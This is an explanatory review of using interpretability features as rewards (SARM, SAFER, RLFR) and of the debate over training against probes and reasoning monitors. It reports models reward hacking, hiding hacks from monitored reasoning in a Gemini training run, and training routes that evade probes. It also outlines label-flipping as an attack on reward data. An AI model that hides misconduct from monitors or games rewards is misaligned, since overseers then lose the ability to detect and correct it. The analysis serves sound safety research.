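They began by training a sparse autoencoder on activations from halfway up a Llama 3 model. They used only the last token of each sentence, where activations tend to reflect the sentence as a whole. Next they discarded the upper half of the language model, attached the encoder to the lower half, froze the encoder and put a single linear layer on top. The reward is

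$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active at the end of the reply and $w_i$ is its learned weight. Training used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on about 80,000 preference pairs. It adjusted the weights and also the language-model layers below the encoder, so the encoder stayed fixed while its input changed.

Afterwards, GPT-4o labelled the features by reading texts that activated them. Four examples show the kind of account this gives:

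| Label | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 |

Suppose a reply explains code for stealing card numbers, and activates the first feature at a strength of 50 and the last at 20 (both strengths are invented). The two features contribute 0.040 and −0.018 to the score, raising it by about 0.022 in total. A developer could see that technical polish was outweighing the harm and change one of the weights.

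A real explanation is longer than this, because the encoder in the largest SARM has 65,536 features and leaves up to 192 of them active for each reply. Some labels also seem more generous than the texts behind them justify. The texts behind "ethical considerations", for example, include the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Whether such labels are accurate is a separate question, but a developer who edits the weights relies on them.

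Zhang and colleagues tried such an edit. They picked the feature most closely associated with safe replies in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the replies in RewardBench 2. The scores of good replies to safety prompts rose clearly, while all the other scores, including those of bad replies to the same prompts, barely changed. This is partly due to the formula, since changing $w_i$ has no effect on a reply in which $z_i$ is zero. The experiment shows that the feature was active mainly where it should have been, but the team did not train a policy on the edited reward, so it doesn't show how one would behave.

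The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 as a judge and 71.8 for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Two smaller SARMs, built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, scored 62.5 and 64.2. The largest SARM did especially well at judging whether replies stayed on topic (96.0), but scored 68.5 on factual errors, far below GPT-4.1's 82.9. Ordinary reward models trained on much more data have since passed all of these overall scores.

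Comparing versions of SARM is more useful. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4. Training the autoencoder on every token, instead of only the last in each sentence, gave 71.5. So the readable features did not reduce accuracy here and seem to have raised it.

### SAFER: finding the preference pairs that matter

Features can also influence a reward earlier, through the training data. In *SAFER* (2026), Shi, Xie and colleagues trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly about safety. They then used a sparse autoencoder to identify which pairs had led the models to prefer safe replies.

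The first task was to find the relevant features among 16,384. For each feature, they added up its activation over all the chosen replies ($h_i^+$) and over all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and computed

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ across features. The constant stops rare features from dominating. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02, although both are three times as active in chosen replies.

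GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the team kept the 32 that got a 5. As a check, people and GPT-4o both rated 500 randomly selected features. Their ratings matched for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than 2 points.

GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet its score of +0.59 means it was more active in the chosen, safer replies. Perhaps refusals activate it by naming the harm they refuse to help with. The ranking can still work in such a case because it depends on which replies activate the feature more, not on GPT-4o's description.

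Each preference pair then got a safety score of its own, based on how much more the chosen reply activated the "safe" features, and how much less the "unsafe" ones, than the rejected reply did. To test the scores, the team flipped the labels of the 5% of pairs with the highest values and trained new reward models. They compared this with flipping random pairs and with flipping pairs according to the gap in an existing reward model's scores. The results on the original RewardBench were:

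| How the team picked the 5% | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels flipped | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The safety score fell by about 20 points while the chat score did not fall, which is good evidence that the features identified the pairs from which the reward model learned about safety specifically. Even flipping 0.5% of the labels, around 500 pairs, cut the smaller model's safety score to 83.1. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the same ranking.

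Using the features constructively brought smaller gains. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety to 94.2 in the smaller model and 96.5 in the larger. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0 and 94.3, so selecting pairs by their features added about 1 or 2 points. There was little room for improvement above 92, and removing more than 4% gave slightly worse results, perhaps because it discarded rare but informative cases.

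### Rewards from attributions

An attribution divides a model's output among the parts of its input. For a reward model, it estimates how much each token of a reply contributed to the score. This could help in training, where the policy writes several hundred tokens and gets one score at the end, with no indication of which tokens raised or lowered it.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, used two established attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, to spread the score over the tokens. Both hide different sets of tokens, run the reward model on what is left, and fit a simple sum to the results:

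$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i'$$

Here $z_i'$ is 1 if token $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and $\phi_i$ is the token's estimated contribution. If scores are about 0.8 higher when "sorry" is visible, "sorry" gets a $\phi$ of about 0.8. The methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to each version of the text with tokens hidden. Koo and colleagues turn the contributions into shares that add up to 1 and distribute the reward in those proportions. They mix this with the original reward and choose the mixture using Bayesian optimisation, which searches efficiently through settings that are slow to test.

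They also prove that attributions of this additive kind leave the best possible policy unchanged. Roughly, the shares add up to the original score, so a finished reply receives the same total as before and only the timing of the reward differs. This protects against introducing a new flaw into the reward, but it also means that attributions cannot repair an existing one. If the reward model favours flattery, the dense version also rewards it, and assigns that reward to the specific words that flatter.

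Any benefit must therefore come from faster or steadier learning. The team trained policies on two datasets and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their replies with those of the starting model, correcting for length. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won:

| Reward | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| One score at the end | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| Spread by attention | 51.4 | 61.4 |
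| Spread by SHAP | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| Spread by LIME | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| SHAP and LIME, optimised mixture | 56.3 | 64.8 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, optimised mixture | 51.0 | 59.6 |

The mixture of SHAP and LIME beat the single score by 7 or 8 points on both datasets. But SHAP alone did worse than the single score on UltraFeedback, and adding attention to the best mixture made it worse. A search that finds good settings should avoid that second result, since it can give attention no weight. Koo and colleagues blame the search, which had only 25 short trials. The results are promising for dense rewards in general, but too uneven to favour a particular attribution method.

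An older idea reverses the direction, so that people explain their preferences and the reward model has to match the explanation. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, applied it to simulated robots learning to walk or hop. The trainer compares two short clips of movement, picks the better one and marks the moments that decided the choice. The method then measures the reward model's saliency, meaning how sensitive its output is to small changes at each moment, and adds a penalty when the sensitive moments differ from the marked ones:

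$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + 0.25\, L_{\text{annotation}} + 0.23\, L_{\text{structural}}$$

The last term encourages the reward model to depend on few moments, as human explanations usually do.

With 700 comparisons, the robots learned faster on average with explanations than without in all three environments, but the difference was conclusive only for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The final reward was the same either way. A program, rather than people, supplied the preferences from the true reward and identified the "important" moments by running an attribution method on an already trained policy. The study therefore supports the view that good explanations can speed up learning, but it does not show whether people would give good enough explanations.

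### Features as Rewards, step by step

SARM and SAFER use the reward model's own features. Prasad and colleagues instead took features from the language model they wanted to improve and used them as rewards to train it. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), aims to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims stated as fact.

Its probes were trained on judgments from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search. Gemini checked about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. It labelled 65% of them supported, 23% unsupported and the rest undetermined. Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to deal with the unsupported claims. Training then repeats four steps.

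1. Locate the claims. The policy writes a long answer, and a probe marks the stretches of text that make a checkable claim, such as a name, a date or a citation.

2. Classify them. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false. Claims at 0.7 or above go on to the next step.

3. Intervene. In a separate context, the policy sees the flagged claim and must maintain it, retract it or correct it, and write a sentence or two to that effect.

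4. Grade the result. One probe estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error, and another does the same for retractions. Both run on the frozen copy of the original Gemma. The same copy, acting as an ordinary judge, checks that the text is legible and specific.

The reward has to allow for the fact that retracting is much easier than correcting. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions succeeded, but only 15% of its corrections did. A correction therefore earns the probe's estimate $p$, while a retraction earns $0.65 \times (p - \lambda)$, apart from some limits at the extremes. The penalty $\lambda$ starts at zero and changes after every step:

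$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.2\,(\hat{r} - 0.4)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the share of retractions. If 70% of the policy's attempts are retractions, $\lambda$ rises by 0.06. With $\lambda$ at 0.06 and a probe estimate of 0.8, a correction earns 0.80 and a retraction 0.48.

At first, the policy retracted false claims far more often than it corrected them, which is harder. After 60 steps, it was properly retracting 50% of the false claims that the probes caught and correcting under 3%. By the end of training at step 360, it was properly retracting 36% and correcting 17%.

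### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 held-out questions. Only a small part of it is a change in what the policy writes unaided. The paper's detailed results allow the reduction to be followed in false claims per answer, as Gemini counted them:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
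| Trained policy, writing without interruption | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Same policy, with corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After discounting the claims that those insertions resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 35 points arise because the policy makes fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after correcting itself. The correction may keep it from building on an early mistake, or may make it more careful. Much of this benefit comes from the procedure. With the same probes and insertions but no RLFR training, the original Gemma already had about 31% fewer hallucinations.

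Training therefore accounts for about 27 of the 58 points. One or two of those come from writing 32 versions of each intervention and using the probes to choose among them. The team also tried the simpler approach of fine-tuning Gemma directly on the graded corrections and retractions. With the probes and insertions, that model achieved a 39% reduction in its single run, much smaller than the reduction with the feature rewards. Only the feature rewards made the unaided answers more accurate. In an earlier version of the project, the team used Gemma's written ratings as the reward, and the policy came to hallucinate more.

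The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original, so it did not get its results by saying less. Gemini chose its answers 50.9% of the time, and its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less. Its score on the tenth, a general knowledge test called MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

When the system inserted corrections, the probes detected only 56% of the false claims, and in about 3% of answers an early mistaken retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. In one of these, the policy generated a statement that it did not know of a real Supreme Court case, then repeatedly interrupted the answer with the same statement.

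Training also made the model less likely to maintain true claims. About 15% of the claims the probes flagged were true. The original Gemma maintained roughly 30% to 40% of these, while the trained policy maintained almost none. The reward scheme explains this well enough, since it rewarded good corrections and retractions but not maintaining a correct claim. The table's last row already subtracts these losses, slightly under one true claim per answer.

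### Cost, and the state of the probes afterwards

Grading every attempt with Gemini during the first 300 training steps would have taken 9.8 million web searches, which Prasad and colleagues estimate would cost $344,064 at $35 per thousand searches. Running the probes cost $3,818 in computing time, about 90 times less. The Gemini figure is a low estimate because it covers only search fees.

However, the comparison leaves out the cost of making the probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions to produce the probes' training data. If each took one search at the same price, this adds about $23,000, and the saving on a single run is closer to 13-fold. The saving approaches 90-fold only if developers reuse the probes for many runs. Even a 13-fold saving would make such training much more affordable.

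The policy also does not seem to have learned to fool the probes, which would have raised their scores without improving its interventions. By Gemini's grading, the share of caught false claims that the policy resolved in one attempt rose from 17% to 52%. This is not a fully independent test, because the team also trained the probes on Gemini's grades, though it checked more than 500 of the labels and grades by hand.

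The probes also kept working when the team ran them on the trained policy's own activations. Picking the best of 32 interventions resolved about 55% of caught false claims, whether the activations came from the policy or from the frozen original. In answers without insertions, the detection probes caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% after. This stable detection rate is less surprising, because training did not reward the policy for evading detection. Prasad and colleagues call the outcome "only a first data point" and accept that heavier optimisation could change it.

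### Working with gradient descent

Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, presents RLFR as an early example of what it calls intentional design. Thomas McGrath, its chief scientist, argues that developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, with little idea of what the model learns from each example. He wants interpretability tools to show them this in advance, so that they can choose which parts the model learns. This would also make better use of human feedback, because a sentence such as "stop talking like a pirate" contains far more information than a preference label, and labelled features could translate it into a change to particular parts of the network.

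McGrath's central principle is that such methods should not work against gradient descent, the process that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss. Suppose the training text shows a model doing arithmetic in pirate speech, and a developer finds the direction for pirate speech in the activations and deletes it from every update. McGrath reports that this fails because the model is still rewarded for sounding like a pirate, so it learns another representation of pirate speech that the deletion does not remove. He expects sending gradients through a probe for an unwanted behaviour to fail in the same way, at least in simple versions.

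RLFR avoids that conflict because its probes read a frozen copy, and in this experiment better corrections were easier to learn than text that misled the probes. Goodfire says it has also found ways to modify gradients that training has not yet got around, but the essay doesn't describe them. Goodfire also says that current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours. The company has a commercial interest in the argument because it develops tools for steering training and has raised money from investors to do so.

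McGrath also addresses the worry, which critics of the programme emphasise much more, that tools used in training will no longer be a trustworthy check on the result. He suggests using some tools for training and others for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, because they run at every step. A test before release happens once, so developers could use slower and more flexible methods, including AI agents that investigate a model's internals. He concedes that this is still hypothetical, and that the separation helps only to the extent that the tools differ. Most of the successful ones so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so if training made one of them unreliable, the others might become unreliable too.

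## The case for keeping interpretability out of training, and the conditional reply

McGrath's plan needs some tools for training and others for testing, and the two sets must not fail together. Critics doubt that developers have two such sets. If they are right, a developer who trains on a probe loses one of the few tools that could have shown whether the training worked.

### The argument and its premises

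Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly favours better thoughts but is also "partially optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". Both changes lower the detector's reading, so the reading alone doesn't show which has happened.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this into a rule in 2025 and called breaking it "the most forbidden technique". Under his rule, developers may train on an AI's output, but never on the method that produced it or on what an interpretability technique finds about that method. If they do, Mowshowitz warned, "you will rapidly lose your ability to know what is going on". *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study, prompted the phrase. It found that a model's written reasoning often reveals reward hacking, and that penalising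 the reasoning can teach the model to leave the evidence out.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes both writers in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and agrees with them about language models, although he defends an exception. Neither of the passages he quotes sets out every step, but the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Behaviour alone cannot show that a capable model is safe, because a model may behave well for bad reasons. People therefore need tools that examine its internals.
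2. Every such tool misses some cases.
3. Training against a tool rewards misconduct that the tool misses, as well as good conduct.
4. Training reaches the missed misconduct at least as easily as it reaches good conduct, or will do so once models are capable enough.
5. Damage to one tool spreads to the others, so developers have no sound replacement.

If all five are true, training on interpretability swaps visible misconduct for hidden misconduct and removes the means of finding it.

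The argument does not depend on the weakness of any particular tool. Byrnes treats anything that takes in activations and outputs numbers as an interpretability system. It could be a linear probe, or a team of researchers who study the model's activations for a week after each step and then rate them for scheming from 0 to 10. If that rating feeds into the reward, training can still favour whatever the team overlooks. Byrnes allows that a tool might become refined enough to detect every bad thought, but he thinks this is unlikely.

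The risk also doesn't depend on a model wanting to deceive anyone. Gradient descent makes whatever changes lower the loss, and some of those changes happen to go around the detector. This is why Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention" to the more common "obfuscation".

### Interpretability as the held-out test

Machine-learning researchers keep some of their data out of training so that they can test a model on examples it has not learned from. Many critics want to keep interpretability out of training for the same reason, so that it can be used to test alignment. A commenter on Nanda's post argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning that led to it, and then the activations behind that reasoning. A developer who trains on the activations has nothing deeper to check, so if the activations then show no sign of misconduct, they may only have stopped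 showing it.

A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), a post in favour of training on interpretability, offers a small model that makes the cost easier to see. Suppose that each time a company trains a model from scratch, there is a 50% chance that the model is aligned, a 40% chance that it is misaligned and the detector catches it, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned and passes. (These percentages are invented.) The company discards every model that the detector catches and tries again. The model it finally releases is aligned with probability

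$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.1} \approx 83\%$$

and misaligned with probability 17%.

Now suppose the company trains against the detector, so that it never catches anything. If training makes all the catchable models truly aligned, the chance of releasing an aligned model rises to 90%. If training only makes them undetectable, the chance falls to 50%. Training beats keeping the detector for testing only if it truly aligns more than 83% of the models the detector would have caught. That threshold is also the chance of releasing an aligned model under testing alone, and one can show algebraically that the two are always equal. So the better the detector, the larger the share of these models that training must align to be the better choice.

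The model favours testing by assuming that the company has the resources to start again and that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. If the same training recipe keeps producing the same fault, discarding models achieves little. The post also objects that real models are not wholly aligned or misaligned. A single model misbehaves on some occasions, and the useful question is how training changes how often this happens.

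A held-out test also loses value with repeated use. By the same numbers, only 10% of the company's attempts produce a misaligned model that goes undetected, but 17% of its released models are misaligned, because it keeps trying until a model passes. Another commenter on the post, who credits the point to Herbie Bradley, concludes that developers should train against a test once it has lost nearly all its value as a test. That would permit training on an interpretability tool once it is nearly useless as a test, which is much less than the post asks for.

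### A penalty on Gemini's written reasoning

Google has published an example of what the critics fear, though it concerns written reasoning, not activations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

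During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Over the same period, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

These percentages have different bases, so counts are easier to compare. If there were 100 hacks at the start, and the signs of hacking rose in proportion to the number of hacks, there would be 126 at the end.

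| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The 61% fall was in the use of such words. Either the model used fewer of them for each hack it mentioned, or many of them had appeared in reasoning that did not lead to a hack.

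*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's comparison with a similar run that did not put this pressure on the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so ordinary training probably does not explain why the model stopped mentioning it in the other. The incident is good evidence that a penalty on reasoning can hide misconduct without anybody intending it. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

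Google's analysis is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because it examined an existing run rather than a designed experiment. One run with one comparison cannot show how the effect varies with the size of the penalty or the model. The comparison is also about wording, so the extra hacking may have had another cause, such as the policy learning that shortcuts earn reward. Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what their written reasoning contains. If that ability made the silence easier to learn, the same mistake at another company might have done less harm.

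The incident provides even less evidence about probes. A policy samples the words of its reasoning one at a time, but not its activations, and reinforcement learning directly changes the probability of each word. Whether this difference protects a probe depends on how training uses the penalty to update the weights.

### Two ways to lower a penalty

Let $s_\theta(x,y)$ be a probe's reading when the policy, with weights $\theta$, processes the prompt $x$ and its own reply $y$. The average penalty is the sum, over all possible replies, of each reply's probability times its reading:

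$$P(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s_\theta(x,y)$$

The weights appear in both factors. They determine how likely the policy is to write the reply, and also which activations it has while doing so. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta P = \sum_y s_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta \;+\; \sum_y \pi_\theta\, \nabla_\theta s_\theta$$

Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, both can be written as averages over the replies that the policy actually samples:

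$$\nabla_\theta P = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]}_{\text{changes which replies the policy writes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y)\right]}_{\text{changes the reading of a given reply}}$$

Fel and colleagues derive the same split for a probe that takes a reading at every step of a long output.

Suppose a policy flatters the user in half its replies, and the probe reads 0.8 on a flattering reply and 0 on an honest one. The average penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Training can halve it by making flattery half as common, which gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. It can also leave the replies unchanged and shift the activations until the probe reads 0.4 on flattery, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Both changes reduce the penalty equally, but the second leaves users with as much flattery as before.

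*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that gradient descent will usually shift the activations rather than change the behaviour, if it can. A behaviour such as reward hacking probably involves representations all over the network, while a linear probe reads a single direction at one layer. Rotating that one representation slightly is a much smaller change than rebuilding the behaviour. This fully supports Yudkowsky's argument for one kind of training, where gradients pass through the probe.

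Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the term that changes which replies the policy writes. It treats the reward as a plain number and does not ask how the number would change if the weights did. Suppose a policy writes four replies to a coding task, and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the replies have advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not affect their signs.) A probe then flags the first reply, which costs it a penalty of 1:

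| | Reply 1 (flagged) | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward before the penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

With the penalty, the update makes the first reply less likely instead of more likely. The update does not push the policy to write the same reply with different activations, although the activations may still shift as a side effect.

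The second reply's advantage rose from +0.5 to +0.75, although the probe did not flag it. If the reply was an honest solution, the penalty reinforced honesty, but if it was a hack that the probe missed, the penalty reinforced a hidden hack more than training without a probe would have. The Gemini run fits this pattern, because a penalty on written reasoning also works by changing which text the policy writes. Blocking the gradients therefore removes the fastest way for the policy to evade a probe, but a slower way remains.

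### How often training rewards a missed hack

The danger then depends on how many of the replies that escape the penalty are reward hacks. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives the example of 32 attempts at a task, of which a good probe flags 16 as reward hacking. The post argues that, because the probe is good, very few of the other 16 can be hacks it missed. Reinforcement learning selects from existing variation, so it should mostly increase honest work.

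The argument is sound for its example but depends on how many of the attempts are hacks. Suppose the probe misses 5% of hacks and never flags an honest reply. If 16 of the 32 attempts are hacks, it misses 0.8 of them on average, against 16 honest attempts, so about one unflagged reply in 21 is a hack. If the task is so hard that 31 of the 32 attempts are hacks, the same probe misses about 1.6, against a single honest attempt, so most of the replies that escape the penalty are hacks.

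The size of the rewards also matters. In the easier task, honest replies outnumber missed hacks by 20 to 1. If each honest reply passes only half the tests and earns 0.5, while a missed hack earns 1, the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective multiplies the odds of a missed hack, relative to an honest reply, by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, this factor is about 148, so the ideal policy would write more than seven missed hacks for every honest reply. When $\beta$ is 1, the factor is only 1.6, and honest replies would still outnumber missed hacks by about 12 to 1. A probe's accuracy at the start of training is therefore poor protection if hacking earns more reward than honest work and training continues for long enough.

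The post concedes that its argument would probably fail against a superintelligent model that was actively reasoning about how to defeat the probe. Its author still thinks defeating the probe would be difficult, and compares it to a person trying to outwit a brain scanner that detects lies with 99.9% accuracy. A commenter replies that a person could gradually drift towards whatever thoughts set the scanner off least. The disagreement is partly about feedback, since the author assumes a model that learns nothing about its reward until it has finished thinking, while the commenter imagines a person who can experiment with the scanner running.

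The post argues for training on the process behind a model's words, because a reward based on text gives a deceptive model and an honest one the same score if their words are the same. The critics also hold that behaviour is not enough, but they use that premise to argue for keeping interpretability out of training.

### Byrnes's exception

Byrnes starts by arguing that people have an innate reward that responds to what they believe about a friend's happiness, even when the friend is far away. The brain must then be reading some of its own learned beliefs and turning the result into a reward, which is interpretability in training by his definition. Yet people do not generally respond to a friend's misfortune by losing the ability to understand it.

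He attributes this to the brain storing beliefs and desires in different places and updating them by different rules. Beliefs change when predictions fail, while desires, which he simplifies to a score for how good each thought or plan is, change with reward. The "interpretability system" reads the beliefs and affects the reward, but the reward adjusts only the desires, so no learning signal from the reward distorts the beliefs that the system reads. A language model has no such division, because the updates that make a reply less likely can change any of the weights that represent what the reply is about.

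Byrnes later withdrew part of the claim in a footnote. Suppose the system's beliefs already include two plans for deceiving someone, one that sets off a detector and one that does not. The reward will not create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make it more common. The system could also reach that plan step by step if a partial version earns some reward. This is the same process as in the table of four replies, and separating beliefs from desires does not prevent it. Byrnes also thinks that human kindness is less robust than it looks in theory. For example, a person who changes the channel during a famine appeal avoids the unpleasant feeling but still knows about the famine.

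So he offers the design as a "not-obviously-doomed" research direction and says it may not be viable. Nobody knows how to build such a division into a language model without making it perform worse. A commenter suggests gradient routing, which sends particular updates only to chosen parts of a network, but concedes that the parts responsible for desires may not exist. The frozen copy that Prasad and colleagues used is a partial substitute, because training does not update the weights that produce the activations its probes read. However, text could still mislead the frozen copy.

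### Nanda's case for the research

Nanda defends studying these methods and leaves open whether anyone should use them on the most capable models. He points out that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want. By current convention, developers accept training on behaviour, discourage training on written reasoning and mostly ignore activations. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internals, and thinks only experiments can show where to draw the line.

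A model's internals may also make some goals much easier to specify. Developers would like to know whether a model did something for the right reasons or behaved well only because it knew somebody was watching. A grader who sees only the reply can hardly tell which.

He expects the methods to work best where training has a good alternative to defeating them, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. A probe has to withstand everything training can find if the policy can do well on a task only by defeating it. When the policy can also do well honestly, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than honesty is to learn, which is much easier to achieve. In the arithmetic with 32 attempts, the same probe was adequate when half the attempts were honest but inadequate when only one was.

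Nanda also doubts that interpretability is yet a test worth protecting. He writes that he knows of no lie detector he would trust, and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety assessments was still experimental and had little influence on them. He considered probes for misuse the only clearly useful application of internals so far. The critics could answer that a tool may be worth protecting for what it will become, particularly if capable models most need inspecting. But this answer holds only if training against today's probes would also damage future tools.

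He questions that last step. Interpretability covers many techniques, and if training defeats a linear probe, a non-linear probe may still work. So may an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Perhaps only the probes for one concept would fail. He admits that he does not know, and that all of these techniques may turn out to be fragile.

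His concern also depends on what the training is for. He is relaxed about using internals to train a model to write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture, since he guesses that this would do little harm to tools for detecting deception. He worries more about using them to reduce reward hacking, which would do more for safety, because it might teach a model to avoid looking deceptive in general.

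### Keeping some measures untouched

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, proposes a rule that many people on both sides could accept. He would let developers train on some measures of alignment, provided that they choose another measure and never train on it or on anything remotely similar. This rule drops Mowshowitz's distinction between outputs and internals but keeps his reason for it.

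It is hard to decide what counts as similar. Suppose a developer trains a model against one probe until the probe no longer fires, then checks the result with a second probe. Before this training, each probe missed 5% of hacks. The remaining hacks are ones the first probe misses, so what matters is the second probe's accuracy on those hacks, not its overall accuracy. If the two probes' mistakes were unrelated, the second would still catch 95% of the remaining hacks. If they shared four-fifths of their mistakes, it would catch only 20%. Two probes could easily share that many if they were built from the same labelled examples, and reading different layers would not correct an error in the labels.

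Two interpretability tools that make quite different mistakes at first might still fail together, because training against one changes a representation that both depend on. Developers can measure how much the tools' mistakes overlap before training, but they can detect joint failure only by training against one tool and testing the other.

Written reasoning is a harder case than activations under this rule. If a penalty drives the evidence out of the text, every monitor that reads the text can no longer find it, however different the monitors are. After training on a probe, developers can at least collect new activations and fit another probe, though this may fail. People also read reasoning without any tool, and Nanda agrees that this made it easier to defend.

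These replies suggest fairly strict conditions. Developers would block gradients through the probe, use the method only on tasks where honest responses can earn a high reward, and keep at least one check that does not share the probe's weaknesses. They would also need the discipline to stop when that check fails, rather than add it to the reward.

A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes a more cautious use of detectors. Developers would monitor a detector's readings during training without using them in the reward. If the readings rose, they would stop training, find and fix the tasks that had rewarded hacking, and resume from an earlier version of the model. The detector would still influence which training runs survive, so hacks it misses would be more likely to last, but this selection would happen a few times per run rather than on every reply.

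### What companies would do with the results

Some critics object less to the research than to what they think a company will do with it. A commenter on Nanda's post says Nanda misdescribes the criticism of Goodfire, which is that the company plans to sell leading AI developers help with training on internals. If that is the plan, the commenter objects to it because those developers need interpretability as a held-out test.

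Nanda replied that he would be surprised if Goodfire ended up helping the leading developers with training, and that his conversations with the company suggested otherwise. He argued that the difficult parts are fitting the method into a developer's own systems and finding the right recipe for its models, and that an outside company can do neither. There are only about five possible customers, and each could rediscover the method for less than Goodfire would want to charge. He guessed that none would pay more than about $25 million. A sceptical commenter replied that helping the leading developers with training was still the most likely outcome, because it was hard to see where else investors expected more than $1.2 billion of future profits to come from. Nanda admitted he was somewhat confused about this too, and thought customers who adapt open models were a more likely market.

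They also disagreed about how soon anyone could use the technique. Nanda thought the engineering was a serious obstacle, and expected developers to attempt it only if the benefit was large. Another commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take at most a few days. Nanda accepted that this version, without gradients through the probe, would be "only fairly annoying". His claim that the research carries no imminent risk is therefore weaker for this version, which is the one most people now propose.

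The most serious objection in the exchange concerns the burden of proof. A commenter expected companies to assume that a useful method does no damage until somebody shows that it does. The commenter said that Anthropic originally trained on its models' written reasoning, and that it took a paper from OpenAI to make the case that such training hides misconduct. If a probe appeared to solve reward hacking and no trustworthy independent check existed, the commenter expected companies to use it by default. Nanda answered that other researchers could easily run the tests, and that he would probably assign someone to do so himself. He added that evidence of hidden misconduct alone would not persuade him. Critics would also have to show that the method had failed at its purpose, or that the tools it damaged were important.

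That answer addresses ignorance more fully than incentives. Outside researchers can test a published method on open models, but they cannot inspect how a company trains its own models, and their results may arrive after the company has come to depend on the technique.

### What would decide the matter

Training against a detector favours misconduct that the detector misses as well as good conduct. This follows from how rewards work, so it does not need to be shown by experiment. The rest of the argument is largely empirical.

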